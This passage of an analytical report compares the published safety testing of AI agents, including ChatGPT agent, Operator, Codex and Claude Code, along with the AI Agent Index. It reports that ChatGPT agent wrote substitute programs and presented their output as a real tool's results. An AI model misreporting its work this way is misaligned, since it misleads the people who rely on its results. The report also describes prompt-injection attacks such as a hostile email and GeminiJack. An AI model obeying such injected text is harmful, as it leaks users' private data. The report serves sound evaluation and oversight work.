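ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator with OpenAI's deep research feature and added a terminal and access to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the agent's scores with those of two versions of Operator, where higher scores are better.

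| Test | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resists leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resists fetching private data and leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

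The third row most closely matches the hostile email, where the agent has to find the salary spreadsheet before sending it. About a third of these attacks succeeded. ChatGPT agent was worse than the o3 version of Operator at resisting both kinds of data theft, even though it could reach more private data. OpenAI doesn't explain the decline, but it published it when it could have reported only the agent's 99.5% score against artificial examples in its text browser.

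These injection scores are for the model alone. OpenAI also built monitors and filters to detect injections, so attacks on the finished product should succeed less often, but it gives no detection rates for these defenses. Google's paper on defending Gemini doesn't give detection rates either. The two companies' scores can't be used to rank their agents, because Google's attacks adapted to the model and OpenAI's appear to come from fixed sets.

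The confirmation results are more reassuring. OpenAI believes the true overall confirmation rate is higher than 91%, since many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. ChatGPT agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages, though OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks in which it might accidentally share sensitive data, and it passed all eight. This is weak evidence, because an agent that leaked data in one task out of ten would still pass all eight about 43% of the time.

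OpenAI also used software to make users supervise the agent. In "Watch Mode", ChatGPT agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation while the agent is working in a sensitive place, such as an email account. Gemini Agent's help page doesn't list such a pause among its safeguards. OpenAI limited what the terminal could download and turned off ChatGPT's memory, so that an injected instruction couldn't extract what the user had said in earlier conversations.

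Anthropic has also published attack figures for its browser agent, Claude in Chrome.

### Severe risks and outside testers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its counterpart to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. For Operator, OpenAI carried over GPT-4o's ratings for persuasion and cyberattacks, then ran new tests in the two areas that computer use might plausibly affect. The first set tested whether Operator could use biological design tools and order materials, and it succeeded in 1% of attempts. The second tested whether it could acquire money and computing power for itself. It rented a server in 60% of attempts but failed completely at the other two main tasks.

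This was a much better way to treat a model with a new ability than declaring it out of scope, as Google did with Computer Use. But the results support part of Google's reasoning, because they show that working through a screen can make a model less capable. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in only 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, and OpenAI found that it often misread long strings of characters on the screen.

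OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached this level, and described the decision as a precaution. This classification required extra safeguards, including two monitors that check all of the agent's traffic for dangerous biology content.

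Several outside groups tested the agent or its safeguards:

- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the agent did better than o3 on tasks that required combining many sources.
- FAR.AI, a safety research group, spent 40 hours attacking the safeguards and found three partial weaknesses.
- The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across the board on early versions. OpenAI patched them, but the institute had not yet tested the updated system when the card came out.

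OpenAI also gave quizzes to people with scientific training outside biology. On questions about the poison abrin, participants who used the agent averaged 50.5%, compared with 44.7% for those who didn't. On anthrax, the two groups scored about the same. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, so the results can't rule out a small one.

The card describes these biological defences in far more detail than those against prompt injection. OpenAI reports that the first biology monitor caught 96% of relevant content and that the second caught about 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test. It gives no such figures for the injection monitors and doesn't name the cybersecurity companies that attacked the agent with injections. This emphasis follows OpenAI's framework more than its customers' needs, since most users are much more likely to come across a malicious web page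 than to plan a biological attack.

### Research agents

OpenAI published a system card for deep research in February 2025. The feature ran on an early version of o3 and could browse the web, read the user's files and run code. OpenAI tested it before releasing it to subscribers. The card also discusses contamination, which can affect tests of any agent with internet access. If the answers are online, the agent can look them up, and its score will overstate its ability to work them out.

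The later card for ChatGPT agent reports a hallucination rate, which Google's posts on Deep Research omit. The agent answered 7.9% of about four thousand short factual questions incorrectly, compared with 4.6% for o3 with web access. On questions about people, the rates were 4.3% and 2.4%. OpenAI says the agent's more thorough research sometimes exposed mistakes in the first test's answer key, which may account for part of the difference. Short questions are also an imperfect guide to long reports, where a true statement can still have a citation that doesn't support it.

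SecureBio found that when ChatGPT agent couldn't install a scientific tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's real results, a kind of error that such questions wouldn't reveal. A scientist who read OpenAI's account would know to check whether the agent had really run the software. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro gave no example of the deception its outside testers found.

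### Coding agents

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code compete with Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to the AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry, OpenAI covered Codex in an addendum to a system card, including the risks of cyberattacks and data destruction. Data destruction is an everyday worry for programmers because a coding agent can delete the wrong files even without an attacker. Irregular, the company that ran the test in which Gemini later entered three companies' systems, evaluated how well Codex could find vulnerabilities, attack simulated networks and evade detection. Those tests measure what a malicious user could do with Codex, not what a malicious repository could do to an honest user.

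Codex also has stricter defaults than Gemini CLI. It uses a sandbox unless the user changes the setting, and at first it can read files but needs approval for every edit or command. After the user marks a folder as trusted, Codex can edit files there and asks for approval only before going outside the folder or the sandbox. A user who declines to trust a folder can still use Codex, which wasn't possible with Antigravity at launch.

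OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes the product's internet controls as well as the model. Users choose which sites the agent can reach for each project, and OpenAI warns that turning on internet access can lead to prompt injection and leaked credentials. The Jules FAQ doesn't describe a comparable setting. OpenAI's warning is useful, but readers also need an attack success rate for the settings people choose.

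Claude Code is less clearly covered by a system card of its own. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry cites Anthropic's card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, as its source on the risks assessed, the safety results and the outside testing. That card includes a section on the misuse of agents, as well as results from a red-teaming benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, so it is more relevant than a card that covers only offensive text. But users can run Claude Code with other Claude models, to which the Opus 4.5 results may not apply.

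Claude Code itself has sensible protections, according to the entry. It asks before it edits files or runs commands, can write only inside the folder where the user started it, and has an optional sandbox. Users can also turn on automatic approval, which lets it take many steps without asking. Tests of Claude Code with that setting on would help them decide whether to use it.

The entry also lists blocked websites and confirmation before purchases as safeguards. These seem to describe a browser agent more than a coding program, which suggests that the researchers used a general description of Anthropic's defences. Readers can't easily tell from the entry which safeguards a programmer would have.

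### Older figures and newer products

OpenAI's figures for browser agents are from 2025, and the products have since changed. When OpenAI moved Operator to the o3 model, it published an addendum with new test results. OpenAI reported that the new version responded safely to 98% of prompts involving harassment or threats, down from 100% for the old one. Publishing the results was good practice because users could see what effect the change of model had. Google had no Jules card to update when it moved Jules to a new model in January 2026.

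ChatGPT agent launched with a model related to o3 and with memory disabled. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, which describes the product at the end of 2025, lists GPT-5.1 as one of the agent's models and includes access to stored memories, although those fields may describe ChatGPT in general. If the agent did gain access to memory, an attacker could try to steal the private data stored there, a risk the July tests didn't cover.

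On a later help page, OpenAI describes a "Cloud browser" that websites recognise through their existing settings for ChatGPT agent. At launch, it could not sign in to websites or make payments, so the 100% confirmation rate for financial transactions did not apply to it, and the risk of an attacker reaching the user's accounts through it was probably much lower. The 2025 figures record what OpenAI tested and provide a baseline for later agents, but they are not evidence that an agent released in 2026 is safe.

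OpenAI also released at least one major agent without its own card. ChatGPT Atlas, launched in October 2025, was a browser with a built-in agent. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) wanted a detailed explanation of its defences against prompt injection, and complained that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent constantly. Srini Devadas, a professor at MIT, pointed out that an assistant needs the user's data and privileges to be useful, so an attacker who tricks the assistant has in effect tricked the user. Two months later, Google's Chrome team gave a fairly good explanation of its own browser's defences.

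OpenAI was due to retire Atlas on 9 August 2026, according to Tabbit's *Is Atlas Browser Safe?* (2026). Tabbit sells a competing browser, so its verdict on Atlas's safety deserves little weight, but it refers readers to OpenAI's retirement notice.

### Answers to the seven questions

| Question | Operator card | ChatGPT agent card |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The January 2025 preview and its safeguards | The July 2025 launch version and its safeguards |
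| Risks named | Harmful tasks, mistakes, prompt injection, severe risks | The same, plus hallucinations and leaks from connected services |
| Safeguards described | Refusals, confirmation, Watch Mode, injection monitor, blocked sites | The same, plus limits on the terminal and disabled memory |
| What OpenAI tested | Mistakes, confirmation, refusals, injection, two severe risks | Confirmation, refusals, injection, hallucinations, biology, cyberattacks, AI research |
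| Results in numbers | 23% of injections succeeded; 92% confirmation rate | 67% to 99.5% resistance to injection for the model alone; 91% confirmation rate |
| Outside checks | Testers from 20 countries, with findings summarised by OpenAI | Unnamed companies on injection; SecureBio, FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute on biology |
| Timing | January 2025, for the first release | Same day as the launch |

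### What the AI Agent Index counts

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, compares documentation across the industry, with 45 fields of information on each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers used only public information and did not test the agents. A second researcher checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

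Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 of them. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. They place Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that report most fully.

That ranking is a fair comparison, but it shows only that Google published more than companies that published almost nothing. Manus and Moonshot AI had the emptiest records, each with information in one of eight safety fields.

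The Index identifies only four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Computer Use is an odd choice, because its card gives no safety figures and it isn't one of the 30 agents in the Index. The Google products listed on the Index's website are Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise, but not Antigravity.

The individual entries help explain why the Computer Use card received credit in the table, which counts a safety field as filled if the entry contains anything other than "None found".

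| Agent | Safety fields filled, out of 8 | Source given for safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 8 | System card for the Opus 4.5 model |
| ChatGPT agent | 7 | Its own system card |
| Codex | 6 | Addendum on Codex |
| Gemini | 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro card |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | Gemini model cards, with Computer Use as an example |
| Gemini Enterprise | 3 | None found |

Gemini CLI gets the same total as Codex. In the AI Agent Index's *Gemini CLI* entry, the field for safety results contains a statement that Google evaluates the underlying models as agents, with links to model cards, including the one for Computer Use. The field counts toward the total because it isn't empty, even though the Computer Use card has no safety results. A card with test results would count the same.

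A known incident could make an agent's safety entry count as more complete. The researchers report that Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. ChatGPT agent's entry is complete except for "None found" under known incidents, so they must have counted that as missing information. Claude Code therefore has all eight only because its entry lists an espionage campaign carried out with AI. Gemini CLI's entry also has "None found" there, even though Tracebit's discovery of a serious flaw was public by July 2025. If the researchers had included it, Gemini CLI would have had information in more fields than Codex.

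Staufer and colleagues meant to record the features of each agent rather than its model, but this was evidently hard to do consistently. The AI Agent Index entry for the Gemini app relies on a model's card, and the outside tests in the ChatGPT entry are tests of GPT-5. In one passage, they also describe ChatGPT agent and Computer Use as the only two systems with a dedicated card, which conflicts with their count of four.

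The AI Agent Index's entry for *Gemini Enterprise*, a platform on which companies build and run their own agents, has "None found" for risks assessed, safety results, outside testing and sandboxing. The entry lists a filter that screens for prompt injection, but the researchers found no published test of how well it works. It also lists an attack called GeminiJack, reported to Google in June 2025, in which hidden instructions could steal company data without the user clicking on anything.

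The totals also vary between versions. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, reports 198 empty fields out of 1,350, while the paper has 227. These differences don't change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely on small gaps between two products. The Index is most useful as a guide to which documents exist, and readers still have to open those documents to learn what the companies tested.

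### Whether a model card can cover an agent

Leon Staufer, the lead author, argues in the University of Cambridge release that many companies focus their safety work on the underlying language model, although behaviour that matters for safety also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. The approval timer in Jules and the list of permitted websites in Antigravity support his view, because both weaknesses were outside the model.

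One reply is that the model supplies most of an agent's ability, so testing the model once covers many products. Staufer partly accepts this, since he sees the industry's dependence on a few models as an opportunity for evaluation and monitoring. OpenAI's tests of hacking and AI research also give the argument some support. ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 in them, so o3's results would have been a good guide to the agent's.

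The biology tests came out differently. SecureBio chose ten hard questions that depended mainly on searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The two were about equal on questions that didn't require much searching. OpenAI had also trained a new model for the agent, so tools may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern fits Staufer's argument. A model card is good evidence of what an agent knows, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent can do with a browser and contains almost nothing about when it will stop and ask.

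Products also change too fast for long documents to keep up. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the agent apparently changed and began answering after one step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on some questions then fell below o3's. A card may therefore be partly out of date on the day it appears.

But the same objection applies to model cards, since Google also replaces models and reroutes requests to new ones. OpenAI's addendum for Operator is a practical solution. A company can repeat a fixed set of tests after a major change and publish a page of dated results. For small changes, it could state which earlier results it still considers valid. This takes much less work than writing a new system card, and engineers need the same results to decide whether an update is safe to release.

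Published detail may also help attackers. OpenAI left the details of successful injections out of the ChatGPT agent card to avoid giving future attackers a "roadmap", but it still published how often the model resisted injections. A poor score might draw attackers to a product, which is a real drawback, but they can also find weak products by testing them. An ordinary user deciding whether to connect an email account has no comparable way to find out how well a product resists injections.
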